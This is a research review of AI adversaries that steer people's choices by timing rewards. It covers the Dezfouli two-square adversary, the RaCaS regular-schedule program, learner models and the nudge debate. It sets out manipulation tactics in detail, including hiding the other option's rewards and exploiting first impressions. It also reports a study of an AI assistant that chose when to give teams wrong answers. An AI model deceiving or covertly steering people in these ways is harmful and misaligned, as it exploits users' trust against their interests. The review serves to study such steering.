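Dezfouli and colleagues considered batch learning but saw an advantage in keeping the learner model. Researchers can run the adversary against it and learn how the steering works by watching how the predicted choices change after each reward.

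### Retraining in rounds

If the adversary takes people into situations that the data do not cover, the designer can collect data on those situations. Dezfouli and colleagues proposed testing the adversary on people, adding their choices to the data, refitting the learner model, and training a new adversary on the refitted model. They expected that repeating these steps would often produce the desired behaviour, but did not try this in their experiments.

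Koster and colleagues used such a cycle in 2022 to steer people towards a cooperative goal. In their game, four players decided how much money to put into a shared fund, and a program decided how to pay out the proceeds. The researchers trained recurrent networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the program to win the simulated votes. They tested the program on new groups and used the new data to improve the networks. They also trained a rival program on simulated players who rationally maximised their own earnings. When 736 people tried both, 57.2 percent voted for the program trained on imitations of people. The preference disappeared when all players started with equal amounts, perhaps because the rational model describes people well in that case.

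In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later tested retraining more fully. They trained a program to allocate money from a common pool that shrinks unless the players give enough back. Its goal was to maximise the four players' combined earnings. The first networks already predicted the results of real games closely, even under an allocation rule absent from their training data. This was probably helped by training on games with many randomly varied allocation rules, whereas the random schedules in the two-square data were all of the same kind.

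The researchers then added data from 453 more groups, including some that had played under the first program, and trained a second program on new networks. Players earned more under the second program than under a simple hand-written rule, which the first program had only matched. Retraining may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers recruited twice as many groups for this comparison, which made a small difference easier to detect, and they did not compare the two programs directly.

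Godara and colleagues also refitted their model in rounds, but they chose each new task to expose the model's errors rather than to steer anyone. The first series they chose alternated almost perfectly between the two outcomes, and a network that had learned only to count how often each outcome occurred failed on it. Later choices included long stable stretches with rare switches. After about six rounds, they stopped finding new kinds of failure. Across 14 tasks with 100 people each, networks trained on the chosen tasks had smaller worst-case errors than networks trained on random ones. A designer could use the same approach to test a learner model before training an adversary on it.

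### Newer models of human choice

A model that predicts people's next choices well may still work poorly as a learner model. In most prediction tests, the model receives the person's real history before every trial, so an error on one trial does not carry over to the next. While an adversary is training, the learner model must generate a whole session from its own choices, so small errors can build up.

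The hybrid models of Eckstein and colleagues keep the layout of a classical learning model but replace some of its formulas with small neural networks. Replacing the formulas for learning from rewards and for repeating past choices hardly improved prediction, from 60.6 percent of choices for the best ordinary Q-learning model to 60.8 percent. Letting the values of all the options influence each update raised this to 65.4 percent. A version with a separate memory of past rewards and actions reached 68.3 percent, the same as an unrestricted recurrent network.

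The researchers then used the models to generate choices. People repeated the same choice for an average of 6.9 trials in a row, while the memory model averaged 7.5 and the hybrid closest to Q-learning only 4.5. In the memory model, a series of past rewards could also change the response to a new reward for up to several dozen trials. An adversary might be able to exploit this effect, and the model's layout would make it easier to see how. Eckstein and colleagues have so far used these models only to predict and explain choices.

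Language models could save designers from fitting a new network for every task. *Centaur* (2024) introduced a model of the same name, an existing language model further trained on written records of 160 psychology experiments. The records cover more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models did, and it worked on some new kinds of task. In principle, a designer could describe a task to it in words and use it as the learner model.

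Centaur may not yet generate behaviour well enough to train an adversary. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task in which people choose repeatedly between two options, one of which is more likely to give a reward. The choices Centaur generated by itself did not match human behaviour. In some runs it kept switching between the options, seemingly at random rather than in response to rewards. An adversary trained on such a model would get little practice at exploiting how people learn from rewards. Both papers used Centaur to predict and simulate people, not to steer them.

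Ordinary chatbots are probably a worse choice than base models for predicting how people respond. Base models have only learned to continue text, while chatbots have also had post-training, which turns them into useful assistants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with post-trained versions of the same models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. The post-trained versions predicted the responses less well, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step.

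These differences are small but have grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The researchers suggest this may be because training for correct answers removes the human biases that models pick up from text. An adversary that practised on such a model could miss weaknesses that people have.

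Post-training does not always have this effect. Centaur was further trained on human choices, and it predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks it had not trained on. The improvement averaged 0.28 standard deviations. Telling a model a participant's age, education or nationality made almost no difference to how well it predicted that person's responses. An adversary could probably adapt to an individual better by tracking the person's choices, as the 2020 adversary did.

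A language model can also give reasons for its predictions. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for writing out its reasoning and then correctly predicting what share of people would choose each of two gambles. On new gambles its typical error was about 12 percentage points, similar to models trained to give only the prediction. The best specialised neural network was slightly more accurate, at about 11 points. The researchers did not use the model to steer anyone, and it could not replace the learner model in the two-square task because it predicts group percentages for separate problems, not how one person's choices develop over a session.

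An AI system that predicts people's behavior better may also steer them more strongly, but few experiments have tested this on people. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested it with an AI assistant that advised teams of three people on trivia questions and chose when to give wrong answers. Two versions of the assistant used different models to predict how the team's trust would change. One model was a formula from psychology that counts right and wrong answers, and the other was a small neural network that based its predictions on the last five rounds. The neural network predicted trust more accurately, and the assistant that used it lowered the teams' scores more.

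The assistants differed in more than their models, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in results came from better prediction. The one with the formula planned through to the end of the game and aimed to maximise the damage compared with having no assistant. The one with the neural network planned only five rounds ahead and aimed to minimise the score. The samples were also small, with 12 teams facing one assistant and 13 facing the other.

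## How the timing of rewards changes choices

The two-square adversary could control only when each option's 25 rewards would occur. The 157 people who faced it still clicked the target on 70 percent of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to steer Q-learners, which chose the target at a similar rate of 73.4 percent, but the two adversaries placed their rewards very differently.

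### Why a schedule for Q-learners fails on people

Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the strategies by watching simulated sessions. Against Q-learners, the adversary placed only a few rewards on the target in the first half of the session and none on the other square. This was enough to keep the probability of a target click at around 70 to 80 percent. If a Q-learner's values start at zero, the other square's value stays at zero until it yields a reward, so even a modest value for the target produces a clear preference. Towards the end, the adversary used up the other square's rewards when the learner was more likely to click the target. It also placed the target's remaining rewards closer together to offset any rewards the learner found on the other square.

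Against the network fitted to human choices, the adversary opened with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. When each adversary played the other's opponent, the share of choices going to the target fell to 55.2 percent against Q-learning and from 76.4 to 58.1 percent against the human network. An adversary that treated people as Q-learners would therefore have kept less than a third of its advantage over an even split. Both swaps used fitted networks as opponents (Dezfouli et al., supplement), so no person faced the adversary trained on Q-learners.

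The swaps show that people's choices follow patterns that simple Q-learning lacks, but not which patterns matter most. One candidate is how people react to a miss. When a Q-learner clicks an option it values at zero and gets no reward, the value stays at zero, and the next choice is no more likely to be the target than before. The network fitted to people sometimes went straight back to the target after such a miss, and the adversary exploited this.

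### The tactics used on people

In one simulated session, the adversary rewarded the target square on trial after trial from the start. This exploits people's tendency to repeat a choice that was just rewarded. Once the learner model had settled on the target, the adversary began to "burn" the other square's rewards by placing them on trials when the model was unlikely to click there.

After the opening run, clicking the target produced a reward only some of the time, because 25 rewards could not cover 70 target clicks. The adversary could choose when to start withholding rewards, and it waited until the preference for the target was strong enough to persist through some unrewarded clicks. This let it save rewards for later while the learner model's probability of clicking the target hardly changed.

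The adversary used some of these rewards when the learner model tried the other square, rewarding the target more often for a short time until the model returned. This tactic requires a dynamic schedule and relies on the strong influence of recent outcomes. Someone who has just found nothing on one side and then finds a reward on the other has a new reason to stay there.

In another session, the learner model tended to alternate. After an unrewarded click on the other square, it usually clicked the target next, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for that next trial. Checking the other square helped the adversary hide its rewards. Someone who checks it 20 times without reward, and always returns to the target on the next trial, gives the adversary 20 trials on which it can use up a reward without the person receiving it.

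These descriptions come from a few simulated sessions, not from an analysis of the 157 participants' sessions. Dezfouli and colleagues also did not remove one tactic at a time to measure how much each contributed. The opening run might account for most of the effect, or the effect might depend on all of the tactics together.

### Learning only from the options one tries

All of these tactics work because people see only the outcomes of their own choices. In an invented example, the target and the other square each have 25 rewards. A participant clicks the target 70 times and finds 22 rewards, and clicks the other square 30 times and finds 3.

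| | Clicks | Rewards found | Rate the person sees | Rewards missed | Rate over all 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70 | 22 | 31% | 3 | 25% |
| Other square | 30 | 3 | 10% | 22 | 25% |

To this participant, the target appears to give a reward three times as often as the other square. Yet on the 70 trials when they clicked the target, the other square also carried 22 rewards, and on the remaining 30 trials each square carried three. The target was never the better choice on average. The participant has remembered everything and calculated the rates correctly, but their clicks are not a fair sample of what the squares offered.

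A statistical test would not have helped. The standard test for a difference between two proportions gives a z-score of about 2.3 here, which most researchers would accept as evidence that the squares give rewards at different rates. But the test is unreliable here because it assumes that rewards are independent of clicks, and the adversary uses the earlier clicks to decide where to place the rewards.

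Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described how the hot stove effect can produce a similar error without an adversary. A learner who repeats whatever has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones. Slower or less precise learning reduces this bias, but also makes the learner more likely to stick with options that really are poor.

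People who overestimate an option keep choosing it and soon find out the truth, but people who underestimate it stay away, so their error goes uncorrected. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the argument to people who choose the poorer-looking option less often but do not give it up.

The Q-learner from the earlier sections, with its learning rate of 0.3 and inverse temperature of 3, can illustrate this. Suppose both options pay half the time, but after early luck the learner values one at 0.65 and the other at 0.35. It will choose the overrated option about 71 percent of the time. Over ten trials at that rate, it would update the overestimate about seven times and the underestimate about three times. Each update removes on average 30 percent of the error, so about 8 percent of the overestimate would remain, compared with 34 percent of the underestimate.

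In the ordinary hot stove effect, a person who returns to the neglected option gets an unbiased sample of its rewards, and enough visits will correct their mistaken impression of it. The adversary prevents this correction by withholding rewards from that option when the person is likely to return.

That may be essential in the two-square task, because people often correct a false early impression when rewards are scarce. *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which two options were identical but people initially saw one more often. When 75 percent of draws won points and the rest lost points, people settled on one option early and kept believing it was better. When only 25 percent won, they sampled both fairly evenly and lost the false belief. Each square in the two-square task also gives a reward 25 percent of the time.

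Vanlooy and colleagues then separated gains from losses. In their first experiment, 300 people drew balls from two bags with the same contents, and each draw won ten points or nothing. The first 16 draws came 12 times from one bag and four times from the other, to make the bags seem different. No lasting preference appeared, even when most draws won. A second experiment, in which people tried to avoid losses, did show signs of a lasting preference. Like the first experiment, the two-square task has no losses, so selective sampling would probably not keep people choosing the target for long if the rewards fell at random after the opening run.

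Other research suggests that people neglect options for reasons besides what they might lose by trying them. *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies* describes people who formed an early preference and then went through a phase without rewards, when they had nothing to lose by exploring. When rewards returned, the preference was somewhat weaker but still there.

People are also slow to notice an improvement that they can see. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared tasks in which an option got better with tasks in which it got worse. People who saw only the outcomes of their own choices later picked the better option 67 percent of the time when the changing option had got worse, but only 44 percent when it had improved. For people who saw the outcomes of both options, the figures were 64 and 52 percent, so full feedback roughly halved the gap.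 This slowness helps an adversary that has to place many of the other square's rewards late in the session, because some participants will be slow to change their minds even after they find a few.

### First impressions

An adversary influences choices more by giving a run of target rewards at the start of a session than by giving the same number in the middle. The clearest measurement of this effect is in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, in which Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein analysed more than 200,000 choices from an experiment by Erev and colleagues. Two hundred students worked on problems of 100 trials each, choosing between a safe button, which always paid the same amount, and a risky one, which paid either more or less. Both buttons paid about the same on average.

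People chose the risky button on 47 percent of later trials if their first risky choice paid the high amount, and on 31 percent if it paid the low amount. The difference was still detectable on the hundredth trial. The first outcome was random, and the researchers compared people who faced the same problem, so this is good evidence that a single outcome caused the difference.

Selective sampling partly explains the effect of a first outcome, because people who start with a bad outcome give themselves fewer chances to see good ones. But standard Q-learning includes selective sampling and did not reproduce such a lasting effect. Shteingart and colleagues got a better match by assuming that the first outcome from an option completely replaces the learner's starting estimate, and that later outcomes adjust the estimate gradually.

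Suppose someone finds a reward on their first click on the target and nothing on their first click on the other square. The standard learner from the earlier example then has a 71 percent chance of choosing the target next. A learner that replaces its starting estimates with the first outcomes values the target at 1 and the other square at 0, so its chance of choosing the target is 95 percent. An adversary facing this second kind of learner should make sure the first click on the other square goes unrewarded, because that click matters nearly as much as the first click on the target.

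Early luck does not always have a lasting effect on how often people take risks. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 382 students, who chose between doors that paid points. In the first block of 80 trials, a risky door gave its better outcome 80 percent of the time for some students and 20 percent for others. The odds were even in the second block, reversed in the third, and even again for the last three. By the end, the groups no longer differed in how often they took risks.

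Half of the trials in these experiments showed only one door, which the student had to click. Students therefore had to keep trying an option after a bad start, when people would normally avoid it and so keep their first impression. The researchers also suggest that the sudden reversal may have led people to treat the later blocks as a new situation. In the first experiment, the early difference did persist through the second block, when the odds were already even. An adversary with a session of 100 trials doesn't need the impression to last much longer.

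### Intermittent rewards

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that intermittent rewards can make a habit harder to break. People and animals keep responding for longer after rewards stop if the rewards had come only some of the time, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes as the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Someone used to missing some rewards needs more misses to notice that the rewards have stopped than someone who was rewarded every time.

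People also differ from a simple Q-learner in how long they keep choosing an option after its rewards stop. A Q-learner assigns a value close to 1 to an option that was always rewarded, and around 0.5 to one that was rewarded half the time. When the rewards stop, both values shrink at the same rate, so the option that was always rewarded keeps the higher value throughout. The Q-learner therefore persists longer after continuous rewards, whereas people persist longer after intermittent ones.

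Intermittent rewards also make an option less attractive while they last. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) found that this drawback can be much larger than the later benefit. In its first experiment, 24 students chose between a button that always gave eight points and another that gave nine on average. For some students, the second button gave nine every time, while for others it gave either 17 or one. After 100 trials, it dropped to one point for everybody.

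Students who had received the steady payoff chose the second button 92 percent of the time before the drop and 3 percent after it. With the variable payoff, the figures were 68 and 6 percent. The variable payoff doubled persistence after the drop, but from a very low level, and over the whole session it reduced choices of that button to 36 percent, compared with 48 percent under the steady payoff.

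The result reversed when the alternative was poor. In a second experiment, one version of the first button gave only two points, and variable rewards then raised choices of the other button from 51 to 58 percent over the session. An adversary creates a similar situation by making the other square look unrewarding. People who expect almost nothing from the alternative have little reason to switch when the target gives no reward. The comparison is imperfect because the students saw both buttons' rewards after every choice, and the variable rewards were larger as well as rarer.

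The paper explains this by proposing that people look back to similar moments in the past, much as CATIE assumes. Someone who has had intermittent rewards has already seen runs of four misses, sometimes followed immediately by a reward. For someone who has been rewarded every time, such a run is new, and nothing in their experience suggests that a reward will follow. People who look back in this way may also respond to regular sequences, which a designer can use as a separate way to steer them.

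### How strong the evidence is

The 2020 result is unlikely to be a sampling fluke. Dezfouli and colleagues included every participant in the two-square analysis, so they could not have strengthened the effect by dropping people who resisted. If the participants varied as much as those in the later competition, the standard error of the 70 percent average would be about 1.4 percentage points. In that competition, the entrants' algorithm achieved nearly the same target share with different participants, which also suggests that an effect of about this size is repeatable.

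Without a concurrent control group, some of the 20-point difference from an even split may come from a general preference for the target's side rather than the adversary's timing. To explain the whole difference, that preference would have to put 70 percent of clicks on one side without any steering. A preference of a few points is more plausible, and the timing would then still account for most of the difference.

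The participants all came from one online marketplace and played for cents, and nobody checked whether they still preferred the target afterwards. The experiment shows that timing can create a preference where there was none, but not that it can overcome an existing one, such as loyalty to a shop or a political party.

### Likes and posting on social media

Researchers can study reward learning outside the laboratory on social media, where users receive likes as rewards and platforms record when each post appeared. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people on Instagram and three discussion sites about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

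Researchers adapted a model of how quickly an animal presses a lever for food to describe how often people post on social media. Posting takes effort, and more effort when posts come in quick succession, but waiting means missing out on likes. When likes are plentiful, a person misses more by waiting, so the model predicts shorter gaps between posts.

Instagram users waited about 18 percent less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when the learning model estimated that their rate of likes was high rather than low. On the discussion sites, the reduction ranged from 8 to 18 percent. The learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70 percent of the Instagram users.

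These records cannot rule out other causes. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more often and take pictures that attract more likes. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them. In one half of the session each post received between 0 and 9 likes, and in the other half between 10 and 19. People waited 10.9 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

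The experiment shows that likes can affect how often people post, at least for 25 minutes. But it changed the number of likes, whereas the two-square adversary kept the number of rewards fixed and changed only their timing. The Instagram analysis also concerned how many likes people had been getting. Neither result shows that changing only the timing of likes would change behaviour.

Later work confirms that people learn from likes but gives habit a larger role. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 684,943 posts by 2,696 users of Twitter (now X). They explored data from 1,138 users, registered their analysis plan, and then applied it to the other 1,558. Users tended to post again sooner after a post that received more likes than their recent ones.

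The best of Turner and colleagues' seven models combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep to one's usual pace whatever the rewards. It fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. More frequent posters showed more signs of habit. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the rewards might influence habitual users less than changing the app's design. If so, a schedule of well-timed likes could have the least effect on the heaviest users.

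Their study was observational, and participants had volunteered their account names while taking surveys on a happiness website. The model also assumes that the number of likes does not depend on how long a person waits before posting. This is probably wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, because the platform's algorithm may make frequent posters more visible, or their followers may tire of them.

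The likes in both sets of records came from other users, who were presumably reacting to the posts rather than following a schedule. A platform can influence how many likes a post gets by showing it to more or fewer people, and could in principle hold back notifications until a user seems about to leave. Neither study had data on such decisions, so neither is evidence that platforms deliberately time rewards to steer people. To test for an effect like the one in the two-square task, researchers would have to keep each user's total number of likes the same, randomly vary when the notifications arrive, and compare how often people post.

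## How regular rewards keep people on one option

A designer can also steer people by rewarding the target option in a regular pattern. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues used this idea in their competition entry, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick). The carrot is a sequence of rewards on the target that people can work out and follow, and the stick is losing that sequence when they try the other option. The team reports that RaCaS outperformed every other entry.

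The design rests on three assumptions: people enjoy finding a regularity and keeping it going, they dislike losing it, and they test a hunch by looking for confirmation. Someone who thinks the next click on the target will bring a reward is therefore likely to make that click. Earlier research offers some support. In one experiment, people gave up money to see information that fitted a stereotype. But the team acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that people want regularity for its own sake.

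### The six stages

RaCaS begins with an unrewarded click on the target, then rewards the next click. It repeats this pattern for 11 trials and then changes the number of unrewarded clicks before each reward.

| Trials | Target clicks that pay | Misses before each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second | 1 |
| 12–25 | Every third | 2 |
| 26–40 | Every fourth | 3 |
| 41–60 | Every fifth | 4 |
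| 61–80 | Every fourth | 3 |
| 81–100 | Every third | 2 |

Each change upsets a prediction the person has just learned to make and gives them a new pattern to discover. The longer gaps also leave more rewards for later trials. Someone who always chose the target would have 21 or 22 of its 25 rewards by trial 80 and the last few by about trial 92.

The count depends on consecutive clicks. Suppose someone clicks the target three times without a reward, then tries the other option just before the click that would have been rewarded. The sequence stops, and it starts again only when they go back to clicking the target repeatedly. If someone makes ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program switches to an easier version of the pattern to draw them back.

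RaCaS places the other option's rewards on trials when a target reward is also due. After three misses in the third stage, both squares carry a reward. A person following the pattern clicks the target, receives a cent, and never learns that the other square would have paid too. A person who tries the other square finds a reward on that trial, but not a click or two earlier.

This works best on people who rarely leave the target. They complete the pattern often, which gives the program many chances to use up the other option's rewards. With people who leave the target more often, the program still has many of those rewards left near the end, when the budget rule forces it to place them on consecutive trials.

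### The competition result

Of the 3,521 people in the competition data, 262 faced RaCaS and the other 3,259 faced rival entries.

RaCaS averaged a target share of 69.8 percent, which is 1.16 standard deviations above an even split. The team entered two slightly different versions, which scored 70.4 and 69.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 5 percentage points, so the versions may be equally good. Each version had its own participants, so the two results also serve as a replication. The average target share rose through most of the session.

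The closest competitor to RaCaS that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report was a static schedule, a fixed list of rewards that was the same for everyone. They do not state its average in the text, but their confidence intervals imply about 65 percent, so it produced roughly three-quarters of RaCaS's effect.

### What the steering cost people

RaCaS participants found about 25.4 rewards on average. Someone clicking at random would expect to find 25, so participants gained almost nothing by trying.

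People who faced the other entries found more rewards, averaging 30.6 among those who chose the target on 40 to 60 percent of trials and 28.6 among the rest. RaCaS participants therefore earned at least three cents less. Because the organisers assigned people to entries at random, this is good evidence that the RaCaS schedule reduced earnings. A likely reason is that many of the other schedules grouped rewards into streaks that an attentive person could follow.

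Within the RaCaS group, people who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest. This is weaker evidence that steering caused the loss, because finding rewards could also have made people's choices more even. The leftover rewards on the other option tended to come in the final trials, so a person who happened to look there late would find several and keep clicking.

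The published averages suggest that participants found roughly 0.27 rewards per click on the target and 0.21 on the other option. For each person, the team divided the difference between the rewards found on the two sides by the person's total. The average was 0.49. (The article's confidence interval for this figure, 0.022 to 0.070, must be a mistake because it does not contain 0.49.) For a total of 25.4 rewards, that means about 18.9 on the target and 6.5 on the other option. Dividing these by the average number of clicks on each side gives the estimated rewards per click.

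That difference is small, given that people preferred one option by more than two to one. If the other option's rewards had been placed independently of people's clicks, 30 clicks would have found about 7.5 of them, one more than the estimate. But the average covers the whole session. Someone who tried the other option early or in the middle would usually have found nothing, and by the time it began to give rewards, many people had stopped checking it.

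### Do people value regularity itself?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that the structure of the rewards attracted people even as they tried to earn as much as possible. Their result fits this interpretation, but the pattern was also useful for earning money. When every third click pays, a person who has just missed twice can be certain that the next click on the target will pay, so someone who cared only about money would also stay for it.

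Ordinary reward learning might also produce a preference of about this size. While the pattern is running, the target pays on between a fifth and a half of clicks, and the other option rarely pays when chosen. The Q-learner from the earlier sections, with an inverse temperature of 3, would choose the target 71 percent of the time if it valued the target at 0.3 and the other option at zero. This calculation holds the values fixed, whereas in RaCaS a Q-learner's values would keep changing and it would often break the pattern by switching away from the target. Still, a person could choose the target about 70 percent of the time without liking regularity or even noticing a pattern.

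Participants clicked the target faster than the other option, and the size of this difference was related to how strongly they preferred the target. The team takes the speed as a sign that regularity discouraged exploration. But people would also be faster at repeating any habitual choice.

The team lists several explanations that it could not tell apart. People may like being able to predict what comes next, or feel in control when their clicks bring a reward closer. A correct prediction may be satisfying in itself. People may also dislike risk or ambiguity, which a regular sequence reduces.

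An experiment could begin to separate these explanations by varying two features of RaCaS separately. One group would face the original program. For a second group, the target would give rewards equally often but after gaps of random length. If this group still chose the target about 70 percent of the time, regularity would be contributing little. Two more groups, one with regular gaps and one with random gaps, would face a program that scattered the other option's rewards at random instead of hiding them. Given how much people varied in the competition, a difference of five percentage points between two groups would be twice its standard error with about 93 people in each.

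A stricter test would remove any financial reason to prefer the pattern. One square would pay on every fourth click on it, and the other would pay on each click with a probability of 25 percent. Both would pay the same in the long run, however people divided their clicks. A lasting preference for the first square would be evidence that people value regularity or dislike uncertainty. Another version would make a square predictable without a pattern by spacing the paying clicks irregularly and turning on a light before each one.

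The feeling of control is harder to isolate. Researchers could let the regular sequence advance on every trial, whichever square the person clicked, so that it stayed predictable but no longer depended on the person's choices. People could then gain by clicking that square only when a reward was due, so researchers would have to compare how much people liked the squares rather than how often they clicked them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also suggest asking participants how much control they felt, how sure they were of the next reward, and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

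### Hand-written rules and trained models

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained reached 70 percent, almost exactly the same as RaCaS, but the two studies used different participants. Even if the participants had been alike, chance could have hidden a real difference of about three points between the programs.

Both programs respond to each click and try to place the other option's rewards where the person will not find them. In simulated sessions, the adversary started with an unbroken run of rewards, whereas RaCaS starts by rewarding every second click. Their results were similar despite these different openings, which suggests that the shared tactics matter more than the spacing of the rewards. This evidence is weak, because an unbroken run is itself the simplest regular pattern.

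RaCaS only has to count clicks and remaining rewards, so it needs no training data or neural network. In this task, anyone who can write a short program could therefore steer people about as strongly as the trained adversary did. Training is more useful when the designer has no good intuition about the task, because it can still find a strategy.

The success of RaCaS shows that a qualitative principle can compete with models of choice. But its lead over the best static schedule is not a fair comparison of principles with models, because only RaCaS could respond to people's choices. In simulations by Dan and Loewenstein, that ability alone added six points, slightly more than RaCaS's lead. The RaCaS team also entered two static schedules, and neither beat the best one. A fairer test would compare RaCaS with a dynamic program built on a good model of human choice, using people from the same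 pool for both.

The two approaches could also be combined. The team calls several of its design decisions arbitrary and regards 69.8 percent as a lower bound on what such a program could achieve. A designer could keep a regular sequence and use a model to choose the length of each stage and the gaps between rewards. It is unknown whether this would work better, and the effect might not be as large outside the task.

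### The dispute over nudges

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with growing doubts about nudges, the best-known form of choice architecture. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found that nudges changed behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and found the average of 0.04 mentioned earlier.

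The correction matters because researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that worked. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if small published studies report larger effects than big ones, unpublished failures are a likely reason. Maier and colleagues averaged the results of many statistical models. Some of these models estimate how much less likely disappointing results are to be published. Others use the relationship between effect size and precision to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

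Their title is easy to misread. Maier and colleagues found no evidence of an average effect, but they did not show that there is none, because the data fitted both possibilities about equally well. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11 and the odds favoured a real effect by about three to one. Nudges that gave people information had an average effect of zero. Those that changed the structure of a choice, for instance by setting a default, had an average effect of 0.12, or 0.23 with the most precise estimates, but the 95 percent intervals for both figures include zero.

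Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections for publication bias and got average effects of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They were more concerned with how much the effects vary. They calculate that if publication bias is severe, 95 percent of the effects lie within one standard deviation of 0.08. Some nudges could then work very well and others backfire, although publication bias may itself create part of this spread. Mertens and colleagues published a reply. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, describes it as conciliatory and says it disputes none of the main objections.

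Other critics reject the idea of a single average. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked at the largest and smallest effects on food choices in the data. The largest, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when served portions that were 50% larger. The scientist behind that study told them it involved no nudging. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Fewer people ordered those dishes, as the researchers had expected, but the meta-analysis counted this as a nudge that backfired. Averaging two such results does not help predict what a new nudge will do.

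The corrections have also drawn criticism. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the reported effects are positive, while the corrected models imply almost as many negative true effects as positive ones. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a peak near zero implies many unpublished failures. But if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published results could look the same with fewer unpublished failures.

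Its own analysis gives an average of 0.37 for positive results, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This average cannot simply replace 0.04, because it leaves out every result in the wrong direction, and a government choosing a nudge does not know whether that nudge will work in the wrong direction too.

Much of this argument does not apply to complete records of trials. Dung describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who had the full records of two American nudge units, teams that test such interventions for governments, and analysed 126 of their randomised trials. The nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in studies published in academic journals. The journal average falls to 6.4 points without one doubtful study of banana labels, according to Data Colada, a blog by Simmons and colleagues. The effect in the nudge units' trials is small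 but statistically significant, and Behavioral Scientist's *Making Sense of the “Do Nudges Work?” Debate* uses such trials to argue that nudges work in real settings.

Later estimates are also low. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses covering more than 9 million people. After correction for publication bias, the average effect was 0.063 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.044 to 0.08. The data include financial incentives and training in decision skills as well as nudges. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges alone. Its small positive average was indistinguishable from zero after correction. The average nudge therefore probably does little, though some kinds, particularly defaults, may do much more.

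RaCaS's effect of 1.16 standard deviations looks much larger than these figures, partly because researchers divide the change in behaviour by the variation between people, so anything that reduces the variation makes the effect look larger. The pasta study is an extreme case. Replication Index explains that everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which left little variation to divide by. The effect was about 0.80 instead of 3.08 when measured by calories in the whole meal.

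Averaging over 100 clicks also makes the standardised effect in RaCaS larger, because much of the randomness in single choices cancels out. Many nudge studies record only one decision per person. If each RaCaS participant had made a single choice, and 69.8 percent had picked the target instead of 50 percent, the standardised effect would have been only about 0.4.

RaCaS's effect is still much larger than that of the average nudge in the nudge units' trials, at 19.8 percentage points compared with 1.4. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the gap, since the organisers announced the competition beforehand and released the data afterwards. The difference in settings is a more plausible explanation, since RaCaS participants had no reason to prefer either square apart from the rewards.

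## How the order of stimuli causes failures of inhibition

An adversary can cause more errors by choosing when people have to hold back an action they are used to making. In Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go experiment, people made an average of 11.7 errors when an adversary chose the order of the stimuli, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

### How psychologists measure inhibition

In a go/no-go task, an orange circle might mean "press the space bar" and a blue triangle "do nothing". Psychologists usually measure inhibition by counting commission errors, which are presses after a no-go stimulus. Omission errors, which are failures to press after a go stimulus, more often indicate inattention or caution.

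The two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone does 350 trials, 35 of them no-go, and presses on 98 percent of the go trials and 30 percent of the no-go trials. They make about 6 omission errors and 11 commission errors, or 17 in total. If they become more cautious and press on 95 percent of the go trials and 18 percent of the no-go trials, they make about 16 omission errors and 6 commission errors. Their total rises to 22 even though they hold back more reliably.

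To separate caution from the ability to respond differently to the two stimuli, psychologists use a measure called d′, which Littman and Takács (2017), in *Do all inhibitions act alike?*, define as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

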